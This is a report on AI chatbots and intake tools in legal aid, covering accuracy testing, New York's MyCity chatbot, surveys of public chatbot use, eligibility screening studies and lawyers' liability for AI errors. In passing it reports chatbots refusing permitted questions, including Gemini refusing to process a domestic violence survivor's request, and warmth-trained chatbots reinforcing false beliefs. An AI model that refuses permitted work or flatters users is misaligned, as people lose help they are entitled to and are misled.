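The bound is about 17% for 16 questions and about 3% for 91. A chatbot that gets one answer in six wrong has about a 5% chance of passing the 16-question test, and one that gets one in ten wrong has nearly a 20% chance. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the team would need the chatbot to answer 299 questions without a mistake.

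These bounds apply only if the questions are a random sample of what the public asks, but the team wrote AVA's questions itself. Questions from court staff are likely to be clearer and more complete than those from a grieving relative who doesn't know the word "probate". The developers also refined AVA's answers to the same questions, so its error rate with the public could be above the bound.

An office needs to test its chatbot with hard questions, like those for Beagle+, to find faults, and with a random sample of real questions to estimate how often the public gets a wrong answer. Before launch it has no chatbot conversations to sample, but it can use questions from its phone line or website, as People's Law School did with its older chatbot.

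The short list is still useful when the supplier changes the model, because staff can put its 16 questions to the new one in an afternoon and catch a serious failure. They would often miss a moderate one, since a model that gets 5% of answers wrong would still answer all 16 correctly 44% of the time. *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI* (Poggio, 2026) reports that LIA has already switched between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and each switch makes earlier test results less informative.

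The cost of testing is mostly staff time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each answer, a monthly test with 91 questions takes about 182 hours a year, and one with 16 questions takes 32. Runyon advises organisations to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for content and review, and 30% of another's for technical work. The software for Beagle+ costs less than $200 a month, so staff cost far more. Offices that work under the same law could share the questions and the checking.

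### Who reads the conversations afterwards

Reviewing every conversation can quickly become too much work for a small team. LIA had about 50,000 conversations in roughly its first six months. At three minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, or the full-time work of nearly three lawyers over that period. At the same speed, the 5,300 Beagle+ conversations would take about 265 hours. Reading every conversation may therefore be feasible for a provincial service like Beagle+ but not for a busy statewide one.

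Lawyers at K&L Gates, a large commercial firm, work on LIA for Legal Aid of North Carolina for free. They write prompts and questions that users might ask, then check the answers against the source material for accuracy and clarity. This is a good way to catch replies that misstate a source, but it is less likely to reveal what the source leaves out, especially if the lawyer does not practise housing or family law. Poggio does not say that the firm's lawyers read real users' conversations, which would reveal questions nobody thought to test.

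Lawyers could read a random sample of 300 of LIA's 50,000 conversations in about 15 hours. Finding no mistakes would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. If they found mistakes in six conversations, the best estimate would be 2%, or about 1,000 conversations with mistakes in six months. A small random sample could easily miss rare but serious mistakes, so the office should also read a larger share of the conversations about court deadlines and violence.

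Another solution is to have AI help review the conversations. *Beagle+ is generating attention*, from People's Law School, reports that the school's lawyers had reviewed every conversation up to that point, and that the school was piloting AI software called Langfuse to assess the chatbot alongside them. Software can read every conversation cheaply, but it may overlook the same things as the chatbot. When Litvak tested AI reviewers on psychology papers, every error that all of them missed was a deletion.

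A reviewer who finds a mistake in a reply can protect later users, but often can't warn the person who received it, because that person may not have left a name or phone number. An office could invite users with urgent problems to leave contact details so it can send corrections, though some would rather stay anonymous. Like Caddy's supervisors, the reviewer also sees only what the user typed.

Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas started with tools for staff, as the New York State Bar Association recommends. It released two internal assistants in spring 2026, one for legal research and one for office procedures. Ayala (2026) reports in *From Pilot to Practice* that the organization's public chatbot, NAVI, was still in preparation in September.

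### How New York's MyCity chatbot failed

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) showed that it was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants because of their source of income. Both are illegal in the city. Days later, Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that the city had decided to leave the chatbot online.

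The city added a warning not to use the replies as legal advice, improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it broadened the chatbot's scope by adding content about general city services. The chatbot then declined many questions it should have answered. City staff analysed 48 such questions and found that it had failed to answer 23 about government services and programs.

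The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that even small changes in wording affected the chatbot's replies. It could not help with summer programs for a "kid 5 year old", but it could for a "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English, who make up a good part of legal aid's clients. The chatbot was also inconsistent when the wording stayed the same. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Testers would miss these problems if they asked each question only once, in a lawyer's English.

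City officials insisted that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the officials had based this figure on a count of recorded prompts instead of all questions asked. Counting all questions, the auditors put accuracy at 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about how many users were dissatisfied. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller counted only the rated answers and put dissatisfaction at 71%, while the city counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied and put it at about 2%. Neither figure is a reliable measure of accuracy, because people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and people who receive a plausible wrong answer have no reason to complain.

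In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to help close a budget gap. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Journalists had exposed the illegal advice 22 months earlier.

City staff had many of the controls that legal aid offices rely on, including disclaimers, topic limits, user ratings and weekly accuracy reports. But they did not withdraw the chatbot over the problems they found. A legal aid office could decide before launch what would make it switch off a topic. For example, it could stop answering questions about eviction notices as soon as a reviewer finds one reply that would have caused a tenant to miss a deadline, and start again only after a lawyer has tested the correction.

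### What people use instead

If an office decides against a chatbot, some of the people it would have served will use ChatGPT. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

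The researchers invited the 233 people to share their conversations, and 77 did. Most often, they had asked about their rights and options in disputes over problems such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits and dismissal. Many wanted help with a letter. One person asked for a script to read on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about tax on a former home. Others wanted reassurance because they felt frightened or powerless. The researchers worry about people seeking both legal help and reassurance from a chatbot, because there is some evidence that training a chatbot to be warm and validating makes it more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs.

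Only 6% of chatbot users had relied on a chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They were less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Chatbot users were younger, more often male and more often employed. The survey recruited participants online, so it probably missed many of the people who have most trouble getting help. Participants also chose which conversations to share, and the researchers have not yet assessed whether the chatbots' replies were right.

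Sargeant summarises a 2024 study by Ryan and Hardie, who put queries based on their English legal clinic's work to general-purpose models, including GPT-3.5. They judged 42% of the responses too generic to be useful and 25% wrong in law, and 21% applied the law of another country, usually the United States. A chatbot with local sources may well have done better, and newer models probably would too, but local law can still be a problem. The non-profit Georgia Appleseed reports in *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* that chatbots rarely cited state law on school cases, and that none consistently told parents to seek legal help.

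It is harder to find out whether people check these replies. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 accounts from Reddit in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. The accounts were posted between January 2023 and January 2026 in three legal forums and three about AI. In 17.3% of them, the writer reported checking the advice independently. In 19.6% of the discussions, writers asked other Reddit users about the advice while the responses could still affect what they did, but most writers reported doing neither.

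Even the 17.3% overstates how many people checked the law, because it includes people who compared the answers of several AI models, as 9.8% of the writers did. Comparing models can expose an invented case, because two models are unlikely to invent the same one. It is much less useful for catching a common misconception, which both models may have learned from similar text.

Owens and colleagues point out that people may have checked the advice without mentioning it, so the true share who acted on unchecked advice could be lower. Reddit users who write about their legal problems are also not typical of legal aid clients. Still, the study suggests that a disclaimer will not get most people to verify a reply. Many turned to AI because they had no access to legal expertise, which they would also need to judge the reply.

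### Is this second-class justice?

Some people object that legal aid chatbots give the poor software while others get lawyers. A lawyer asks about facts the client didn't know were important, negotiates with the other side and owes the client professional duties. In eviction and debt cases, the landlord or creditor usually has a lawyer. Owens and colleagues found that users reported success with AI least often when the other side had professional representation, although these self-reports can't show what caused the result. Critics may also fear that a funder who sees 50,000 chatbot conversations will conclude that the office needs fewer lawyers.

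Defenders reply that most of these people would never have had a lawyer, so a chatbot should be compared with what they would do without it. Bay Area Legal Services built Bailey B. for tenants who don't qualify for its free help but can't afford an attorney. Without Bailey B., those tenants might search the web, do nothing or ask a general chatbot that no local lawyer has tested.

This is a strong argument for someone who has no other help, but in the JUSTICE survey, 94% of chatbot users had another source of help. For them, a chatbot might replace a call to an adviser who would have noticed something the chatbot missed. A wrong reply can also be worse than no reply. A tenant who wrongly reads that she has no defence may move out, when she might still have gone to her hearing if she had found nothing online.

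A chatbot also cannot reach everyone who needs help. In *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, says that AI is meeting some unmet need but "not helping the most excluded or marginalised". An office that moved money from its phone line to a chatbot could therefore help more people in total but stop helping some of those in the greatest difficulty.

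In Global Voices, Malik (2026) questions whether a correct answer is enough. She imagines a woman facing eviction who gets a clear explanation of her rights and a letter to her landlord, but doesn't know where to submit the letter and has no institution to enforce her rights. No chatbot can make a landlord negotiate or an employer pay. Easier drafting may also send more complaints to public bodies that already struggle to answer them. Malik cites promising projects, including an Australian tool that has helped with more than 400 complaints and a Nigerian one with over 33,000 users, but these figures do not show how many complaints succeeded.

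Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could establish. An office could randomly offer people it can't represent its existing web pages, a chatbot or a short call with an adviser. If the chatbot group did better than the web page group, the defenders would be right that the chatbot improves on what those people have now. If the call group did much better still, the critics would have good evidence that software is an inferior substitute for a person.

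The researchers would need to follow everyone they offered help, whichever kind it was, including people who never opened the chatbot. Otherwise, they would leave out the people who find the technology hardest to use. Court records could show whether tenants responded in time, attended the hearing and lost the case. But researchers would have to ask tenants whether they kept their homes or gained time to move, because many cases end in settlements that the records barely describe. They should also report results by age, language and disability.

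Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of tenants with only the web pages fail to respond to an eviction case, researchers would need roughly 1,500 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. A service as busy as LIA might recruit that many, although only some of its conversations are about eviction cases.

Sargeant's review found no study that examined whether an AI tool had measurably changed anyone's legal outcome. The randomised trial of Housing Helper, due to report in spring 2027, could provide evidence on this if it follows tenants until their cases end. But a trial of individual tenants could not show whether funders cut lawyers' posts after a chatbot launches. That would require comparing how many people each office represents in the years before and after the launch.

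## Can software decide who gets legal aid?

Current software can usually identify an applicant's legal problem and apply simple eligibility rules. It is much worse at uncovering dangers that the applicant hasn't mentioned, and nobody has tested it on enough real applicants to justify letting it turn people away. An office can still save time by letting the software pass applicants on but leaving every refusal to staff.

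### Three decisions in one call

When a tenant phones a legal aid office, the intake worker triages her case by deciding what the legal problem is, how urgent it is and whether she qualifies. Eligibility usually depends on a means test, which covers income and savings, and a merits test of whether the case is strong or important enough to take.

The means test is the most rule-bound of these. Once the worker knows the tenant's income, household size and address, she only has to compare them with fixed limits. She can still need judgment to assess the facts, for example when a tenant's household income is high but her husband controls all of it.

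The merits test depends much more on judgment. In England and Wales, it includes the case's prospects of success. According to *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024), intake workers in Missouri may have to decide how severe a housing defect is, and an office's priorities can change from week to week as grants start and end. To name the problem, a worker has to fit an untidy story into a fixed list of categories. Urgency depends partly on dates, which a worker can ask for, but also on danger, which a frightened caller may not mention.

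Wrong refusals are harder to notice than wrong acceptances because nobody opens a file for the person refused. Offices rarely publish their intake rules, so that person has little reason to complain, and the office's records list them as ineligible. Sargeant describes the same problem in justice data generally. Because many legal needs never reach an adviser or a court, the people the system serves worst are probably the least visible in its data. Software trained on an office's past decisions would learn the wrong refusals as correct answers.

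### Naming the legal problem

An early attempt at automatic triage shows how unevenly such software can work. Justice Connect, an Australian charity that matches people with volunteer lawyers, had 243 lawyers label 4,062 requests for help in 2020 and 2021. The lawyers chose from 33 categories, including "not a legal issue". In *Semi-automatic Triage of Requests for Free Legal Assistance*, Mistica, Lau and colleagues (2021) used the labels to train BERT, an older kind of language model that sorts text but doesn't write replies.

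They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the model finds).

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall reduces it. The best model scored 0.671, with a precision of 0.781 and a recall of 0.588. When it assigned an area of law, it was right nearly four times in five, but it missed about two in five of the areas the lawyers had chosen.

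For people over 65 the score was 0.540, mainly because the model found 44% of the right labels. Mistica and colleagues checked whether older people had asked about harder subjects, and found that most of their requests fell in areas where the model usually did well. The sample contained 102 requests from older people, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants the score was 0.638, but with 54 requests a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The model scored slightly above the average for low-income applicants, public housing tenants and people at risk of homelessness.

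The model's results were too weak to use in nine of the 33 categories. It never correctly identified five of these, including native title, which had only one example. Mistica and colleagues considered the results for another nine untrustworthy, including personal safety, where the model missed 103 of 168 requests.

They preferred a model that missed labels to one that assigned wrong ones, because a volunteer lawyer would soon notice if a case involved another area of law. That reasoning works only if a lawyer sees the case. The model labelled 145 requests "not a legal issue", and the lawyers disagreed about 37 of them. If Justice Connect had used that label to refuse people, about a quarter of those it refused would have had a legal problem. The charity was still building its tool in March 2022, according to Pro Bono News' *The robot-led solution helping marginalised communities find legal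 help* (2022).

Newer models do much better at this task. In *That's So FETCH*, Steenhuis (2025) tested a classifier called FETCH on 419 real requests to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. FETCH combines the answers of three inexpensive LLMs with a keyword search and an older classifier, then offers the two most likely of 244 categories. It scored 97.37%, compared with 96.66% for GPT-5 alone and 59.43% for the older classifier alone. Steenhuis judged that four of its 11 errors were probably mistakes by the staff who had labelled the requests.

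These percentages are not comparable with Justice Connect's F1 scores. The test allowed FETCH two guesses per request and gave half credit for identifying only the broad area of law, and staff had labelled roughly 300 of the requests by broad area alone. The test also included only 19 requests that staff had classed as "no legal problem", too few to show whether FETCH can safely screen people out.

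The classifier is already in use. Oregon State Bar's *Lawyer Referral Service* offers people who want to hire a lawyer a match in three to four minutes, or a phone number if they would rather talk to someone. The Virginia Legal Aid Society uses FETCH in its phone intake. Steenhuis also supplies the kind of product he is evaluating, because his own group, Lemma, builds AI intake systems. Boston Bar Association's *Expanding access to justice with online tools* lists Greater Boston Legal Services and Mid-Missouri Legal Services among the other groups Lemma builds them for.

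### Judging urgency

None of these tests measured urgency directly, but a later study tested whether FETCH's follow-up questions bring out facts that applicants leave out. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) invented 200 requests, each missing one decisive fact. For 69% of the requests, FETCH asked a question that would have revealed the missing fact.

In one request, the applicant wants to separate from her partner after many disagreements. She doesn't mention that her partner has cut off her access to their bank account, a sign of domestic abuse. Of the 20 requests of this type, only two led FETCH to ask a question that would have revealed the abuse. This is probably because FETCH asks questions to choose a category, and "divorce" already seemed to fit. An experienced intake worker asks questions to find out whether the caller is safe.

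The requests were synthetic, and another AI model decided whether each question matched the hidden fact, so the 10% is only a rough guide. Real applicants might mention abuse unprompted, or deny it when asked. Whatever the exact rate, an office can add questions about violence to its form for every family case, as specialists recommend, without relying on a model to generate them. It can also add questions about court dates. In four of the employment requests, FETCH had information that a state agency had scheduled a hearing but still filed the case under general employment law.

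Filters meant to catch dangerous messages can block victims of violence who need help. Steenhuis and Harvey considered adding a filter for threatening language but worried that it would screen out people reporting violence against themselves. In the earlier Missouri tests, Google's Gemini refused to process a request from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord would not renew her lease. An office should send an applicant straight to a staff member whenever the software fails to answer.

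### Applying the eligibility rules

The Missouri project is the most detailed test of how well LLMs judge eligibility. Steenhuis and Westermann worked with four legal aid programmes to build a screening tool for tenants. Ordinary code checks the tenant's location and whether her income is within the legal limits. She then describes her problem, and an LLM compares the description with the programme's intake rules. The LLM returns a finding that she appears to qualify, a finding that she doesn't, or a follow-up question.

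The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 invented scenarios, each under the rules of three programmes. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an average F1 score of 0.82 across the three possible replies, while the others scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The models had been instructed to avoid wrong refusals. Out of 384 replies, they wrongly refused someone three times, wrongly accepted someone 49 times and asked a needless question 83 times.

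An office that chose a model by its F1 score would overlook how many applicants the model wrongly refuses, which is the figure that matters most to them. GPT-4-turbo had the best score but made one of the three wrong refusals, and GPT-4o-mini, in second place, made the other two. The six models with lower scores made none, largely because they seldom refused anybody. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 28% of the applicants it should have refused.

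The scenarios were also tidier than real requests, since ChatGPT wrote the first drafts. A supervising attorney who reviewed 11 longer simulated conversations agreed with the result in 73% of them and found that the tool had missed useful questions in 63%. The tool had particular trouble judging the merits of a case. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* gives the example of flimsy doors and missing locks, which the software struggled to classify as severe or minor. To judge how serious those defects were, a lawyer would want to know whom the tenant was trying to keep out.

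By April 2025 the Missouri tool had been live for about six weeks and cost roughly five cents per use. Tenants can skip it, and it only predicts whether they qualify, so anyone can still phone the office. But a tenant who reads that she probably doesn't qualify may decide not to wait on hold for hours to find out, and she would then be missing from the records, just as if someone had refused her.

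Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a stricter limit. When Stanford students built an intake chatbot for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, its lawyers insisted that only a person could decide that somebody was ineligible. In one test, an applicant earned slightly too much but had a disability that might qualify her for an exception, and the chatbot marked the case for staff to review. The chatbot agreed with human experts on about 90% of 16 scenarios and turned away nobody who was eligible, but a test this short, like the 16-question test of Alaska's chatbot, could easily miss frequent mistakes.

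One of Stanford's 2026 student teams tried to automate a housing hotline's full intake of more than 100 questions. In *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, Hagan and Al Haider (2026) recommend using fixed rules wherever they work and adding AI only where they don't. They also warn that a model can lose facts from early in a long conversation without any sign that it has done so. The lost fact might be the disability that made the applicant eligible, so the system should store each answer as soon as the applicant gives it.

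### Only a person may refuse

The San Bernardino lawyers' condition can serve as a general rule: software may pass an applicant on, but only a person may refuse one. Staff then spend their time on possible refusals, where a mistake would otherwise stay hidden.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 400 of them are eligible, and the software correctly classifies 90% of the eligible applicants and 90% of the ineligible ones. These numbers are invented.

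| | Software passes on | Software suggests refusing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Not eligible | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

If the software made the final decision, 40 eligible people would lose their chance of help. Under the rule, a member of staff reads the 580 suggested refusals and skips the other 420 files. If she catches 80% of the wrongful refusals, she corrects 32 and misses eight. Eligible people are then refused only if the software and the reader both make a mistake, which happens to 2% of them (10% × 20%).

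The drawback is that 60 ineligible people also go forward. An intake interview at San Bernardino takes 20 to 30 minutes, so interviewing all 60 would take about 25 hours. These applicants also lose time waiting for an interview when they could have been looking for help elsewhere.

An office could make the software more cautious about suggesting refusals. Suppose it suggested refusing only 2% of eligible people and 60% of ineligible ones. Staff would have 368 suggested refusals to read, and after their review only one or two eligible people would be refused instead of eight. But 240 ineligible people would go forward, and their interviews would take 100 hours. If reading a suggested refusal takes five minutes, the cautious setting would take about 57 extra hours of staff time and prevent about six more wrongful refusals, or roughly nine hours for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on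 what else the office could do with the time.

The 80% catch rate is optimistic. Only one in 14 or 15 of the suggested refusals is wrong, so reviewers are at serious risk of automation bias. The file may also lack a decisive fact, such as violence that nobody asked about. Staff can confirm from the file that an applicant lives outside the office's service area, but they should phone the applicant before deciding on a refusal on the merits.

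The office can estimate how many mistakes remain by giving a full interview to a random sample of the people it has refused. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, eight of the 548 people finally refused are eligible, so a sample of 50 would contain none of them about half the time.

A harder objection is that many eligible people get no help because the office has no capacity. Suppose the office in the example can take 200 cases. If software ranks the people it passes on, it in effect refuses everyone below 200th place, even though it never suggested refusing them. The rule therefore has to cover ranking too. Staff should set the priorities, and a person should look at each case about to fall below the cutoff. For the same reason, a screening tool that predicts eligibility should send doubtful applicants to a person instead of telling them they probably don't qualify.

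People also wrongly refuse applicants. In the Missouri study, two of GPT-4-turbo's nine apparent errors turned out to be the researchers' own mistakes. They had marked a Kansas City tenant with a support animal for refusal, but the model had applied the local rules, which cover anyone at risk of eviction. An office could also use software to flag applicants whom staff have refused but who seem to meet the rules, so that a second person can review the decision.

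### What European and British law requires

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A law, a contract or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. If the exception relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

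A state authority that refuses legal aid by software alone almost certainly falls under Article 22, because it denies the applicant something that a statute entitles her to seek. A charity has no legal duty to take her case, but its refusal could leave her without a lawyer in an eviction, and that effect is probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Article 22 would not normally cover software that only labels her problem as housing law, but it might if the software labels the problem "not a legal issue" and ends the conversation.

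Article 22 might still apply even if an employee clicked "confirm" on each refusal. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a software rating that an applicant is ineligible could itself be a decision if staff nearly always follow such ratings.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell people about them and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A British advice charity could therefore let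 software refuse people who live outside its area, but it would need explicit consent or a specific legal basis if the software also weighed an applicant's disability.

These safeguards mainly help people who know that something went wrong. An applicant who believes she is ineligible won't contest a refusal. Requiring a human to make that decision protects her even if she does nothing, so the rule gives applicants more protection than the British minimum.

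The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself, and classes it as high-risk when public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to assess eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Publicly funded legal aid could fit that description. But the Act's explanatory text lists healthcare, social security, social services and housing assistance without mentioning legal aid, so a court or regulator could reasonably decide either way. A charity that spends only its own donations is probably outside this category.

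The Act also classes as high-risk systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to particular facts. This seems to cover tools that help German courts decide on legal aid, since the court hearing a civil case decides whether a party gets it and considers the prospects of success. Software that only performs a narrow or preparatory step can be exempt from the high-risk category, so a tool that sorts requests by area of law may well qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which could include automatically evaluating their finances.

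Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a person to decide each refusal. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

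None of these laws covers a Missouri office screening local tenants. American offices that want the same protection have to adopt it as their own policy.

### Whether people think the process is fair

A legally sound procedure can still seem unfair to the people who go through it. Sargeant finds that people judge AI in the justice system largely by whether they are treated with dignity, deal with a human being and get an independent judgment. She reports UK experiments in which members of the public responded to short descriptions of tribunal cases. Even when AI only assisted, people could see the process as less fair and less dignified.

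This result conflicts somewhat with the larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which even minimal human review made an algorithm seem about as fair as a judge. The results may differ because of the type of case or the questions the researchers asked. The British evidence suggests that adding a nominal reviewer to a legal aid screening tool might not even make the process look fair.

Vignettes also leave out the usual alternative to automated screening. Someone reading about a tribunal can assume that a judge would otherwise handle the whole case, but a tenant phoning legal aid may otherwise wait an hour on hold and never reach anyone. She might prefer a quick answer from software, particularly if the answer is yes. In San Bernardino, volunteers who tried the chatbot said they would be comfortable using it and trusted that their information would reach a real lawyer. However, these volunteers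 were not clients facing eviction, and none had been refused help.

Talking to a person probably matters most to an applicant when she is refused legal aid. She can explain what the form left out, ask why she doesn't qualify and find out where else to go. The person refusing her may also learn something that changes the decision.

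## Who is answerable when AI-assisted legal help is wrong?

Suppose a legal aid office takes our tenant's eviction case, and a paralegal uses an AI tool to draft a letter telling the tenant how to respond. The letter lists the deadline for filing an answer with the court as ten days, when it is actually five. A lawyer approves the draft without checking the date. The tenant files on the eighth day and learns that the court has already ruled for the landlord.

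The lawyer who approved the letter can face professional discipline and a claim for compensation. His supervisor and the office may be answerable too, but the software company usually owes the tenant nothing. The tenant bears the loss unless a court reopens her case or somebody compensates her.

### One wrong deadline

The lawyer can't excuse a mistake by blaming the software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI, with the sliding scale of checking described earlier. A list of possible arguments needs little checking at first, because the lawyer will research the ones he uses. A filing deadline needs a full check, because he can count the days from the court papers in a minute and the client can lose her home if the date is wrong. A commentator in The Bar Examiner calls uncritical reliance on AI-written content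 "almost certainly malpractice".

To win compensation, the tenant normally has to prove that she would have done better with the right date. She may have a strong claim if the landlord's notice was invalid, but if she owed the rent and had no defence, a court may find that she lost only a few weeks in the flat. Under an earlier ABA opinion, the lawyer must also tell her promptly about a serious mistake. Prompt notice may help her more than a lawsuit, because many courts can set aside a judgment against someone who missed a deadline for a good reason, provided they ask quickly.

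His supervisor has separate duties. Under the ABA's Model Rules, lawyers who manage others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff, including paralegals, work to a lawyer's standards. Opinion 512 applies this duty to AI, so managers should set clear policies and train people. A supervisor who let letters go out unchecked against the court papers could be in breach even if she never saw this letter.

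The office is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and its insurance is the tenant's most likely source of compensation. The federal Volunteer Protection Act may shield a volunteer lawyer from a claim for ordinary negligence, but it doesn't shield the organisation. Most American states discipline only individual lawyers, while in England and Wales the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can also act against firms. The judge in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* referred two solicitors and their firm to the SRA because appeal documents contained false authorities apparently written by AI, according to Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*.

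The tenant has no contract with the software company. The office does, but such contracts often promise little about accuracy and cap damages. The office might recover something if the company broke a specific promise, such as keeping the court rules in its software up to date. The tenant could try a product liability claim, but American courts have mostly limited those to physical injury and property damage.

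Courts often hold clients to their lawyers' mistakes as well. Washington State Bar News' *Fessing Up* (2025) gives the example of a federal appeals court that dismissed an appeal partly because the brief cited a case that didn't exist.

### What a signature certifies

New York's rule on AI in court papers took effect on 1 June 2026 as Part 161 of the court system's rules. According to the New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), lawyers and parties may use AI and should not have to disclose it. Courts may adopt a model rule under which a signature certifies careful review and users are expected to understand the tool's limits. A court that adopts it may sanction them if the paper contains "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed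 the rule thought it applied existing duties to AI rather than creating a new one.

The model rule would not have caught the error in our tenant's deadline, because it covers papers filed in court or served on another party, not letters to clients. Even in a court paper, giving the wrong number of days for a real deadline is not obviously a fabrication.

In England and Wales, an immigration tribunal now requires a more demanding statement. Lawyers who ask the Upper Tribunal for judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, must confirm that each case they cite exists, can be found from the citation, and supports the point they cite it for. The third requirement covers real cases cited for a point they do not support, like the Missouri one described earlier. But neither the tribunal's statement nor New York's certificate covers a defence that the writer never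 mentions.

How much a lawyer must check AI output is still in dispute. Opinion 512 accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less verification, but a commentator in the National Law Review argues that this is wrong. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has been stricter about court filings. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that the judges fined each lawyer $15,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally "read and verified".

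The stricter view seems right for citations, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and even commercial legal products made mistakes in the tests described earlier. A sliding scale makes sense for other work, such as suggesting questions to ask a client, where reading every source would take more time than the prevented mistakes justify. However, Williams finds little evidence that would help a lawyer decide where on the scale a particular tool belongs.

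New York's model rule also applies to people without lawyers, and more of them may soon be signing text they did not write. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged AI-generated text in about 18% of complaints in 2026, up from roughly 1% in 2023. This software makes mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. A tenant can check on a free website whether a case exists, but she is much less able to judge whether it is still good law or whether she has left out a better argument.

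### The law centre that did not check its barrister

The leading English case involved a charity much like our tenant's office. Haringey Law Centre, in north London, represented a homeless man after his council refused him temporary housing while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist in her written legal grounds. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house him during the review, when the statute only allowed it to. Checking only whether the cases existed would have missed this second mistake.

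According to the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the cases the barrister had cited. The law centre's paralegal asked the barrister for copies and kept asking over the following weeks. The barrister instead drafted a reply that called the false citations "cosmetic errors". The paralegal sent the draft to her supervisor, a solicitor who was also the charity's chief executive. He told her to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

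The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also disallowed £5,000 of the law centre's fees, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced "fake citations" to court*. The case therefore cost the law centre, a charity, £7,000. Its solicitor explained that it had minimal public funding and a very large caseload, relied on specialist barristers, and had never routinely checked their citations. He has since told his staff to check all of them.

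Nobody established that AI had invented the cases. The barrister denied using it for research, then said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court found enough evidence to consider proceedings for contempt of court but decided against them, partly because she was so junior and questions about her training remained unanswered. It referred her to her regulator.

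The judges extended responsibility beyond the person who had typed the citations. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has to check it as if it were their own. Managing partners and heads of chambers, who lead groups of barristers, must take practical steps to ensure that everyone understands these duties. The judges warned that future hearings would examine whether they had done so.

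The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) went further on supervision. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* reports that a solicitor whose firm had cited false cases blamed a part-time trainee who hadn't verified them. The tribunal held that a supervisor who misses false cases in a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses them in his own. Otherwise a busy solicitor could reduce his responsibility by giving the work to someone less experienced. The tribunal also applied the *Ayinde* guidance to accredited immigration advisers who are not solicitors, and some of these advisers work for advice charities.

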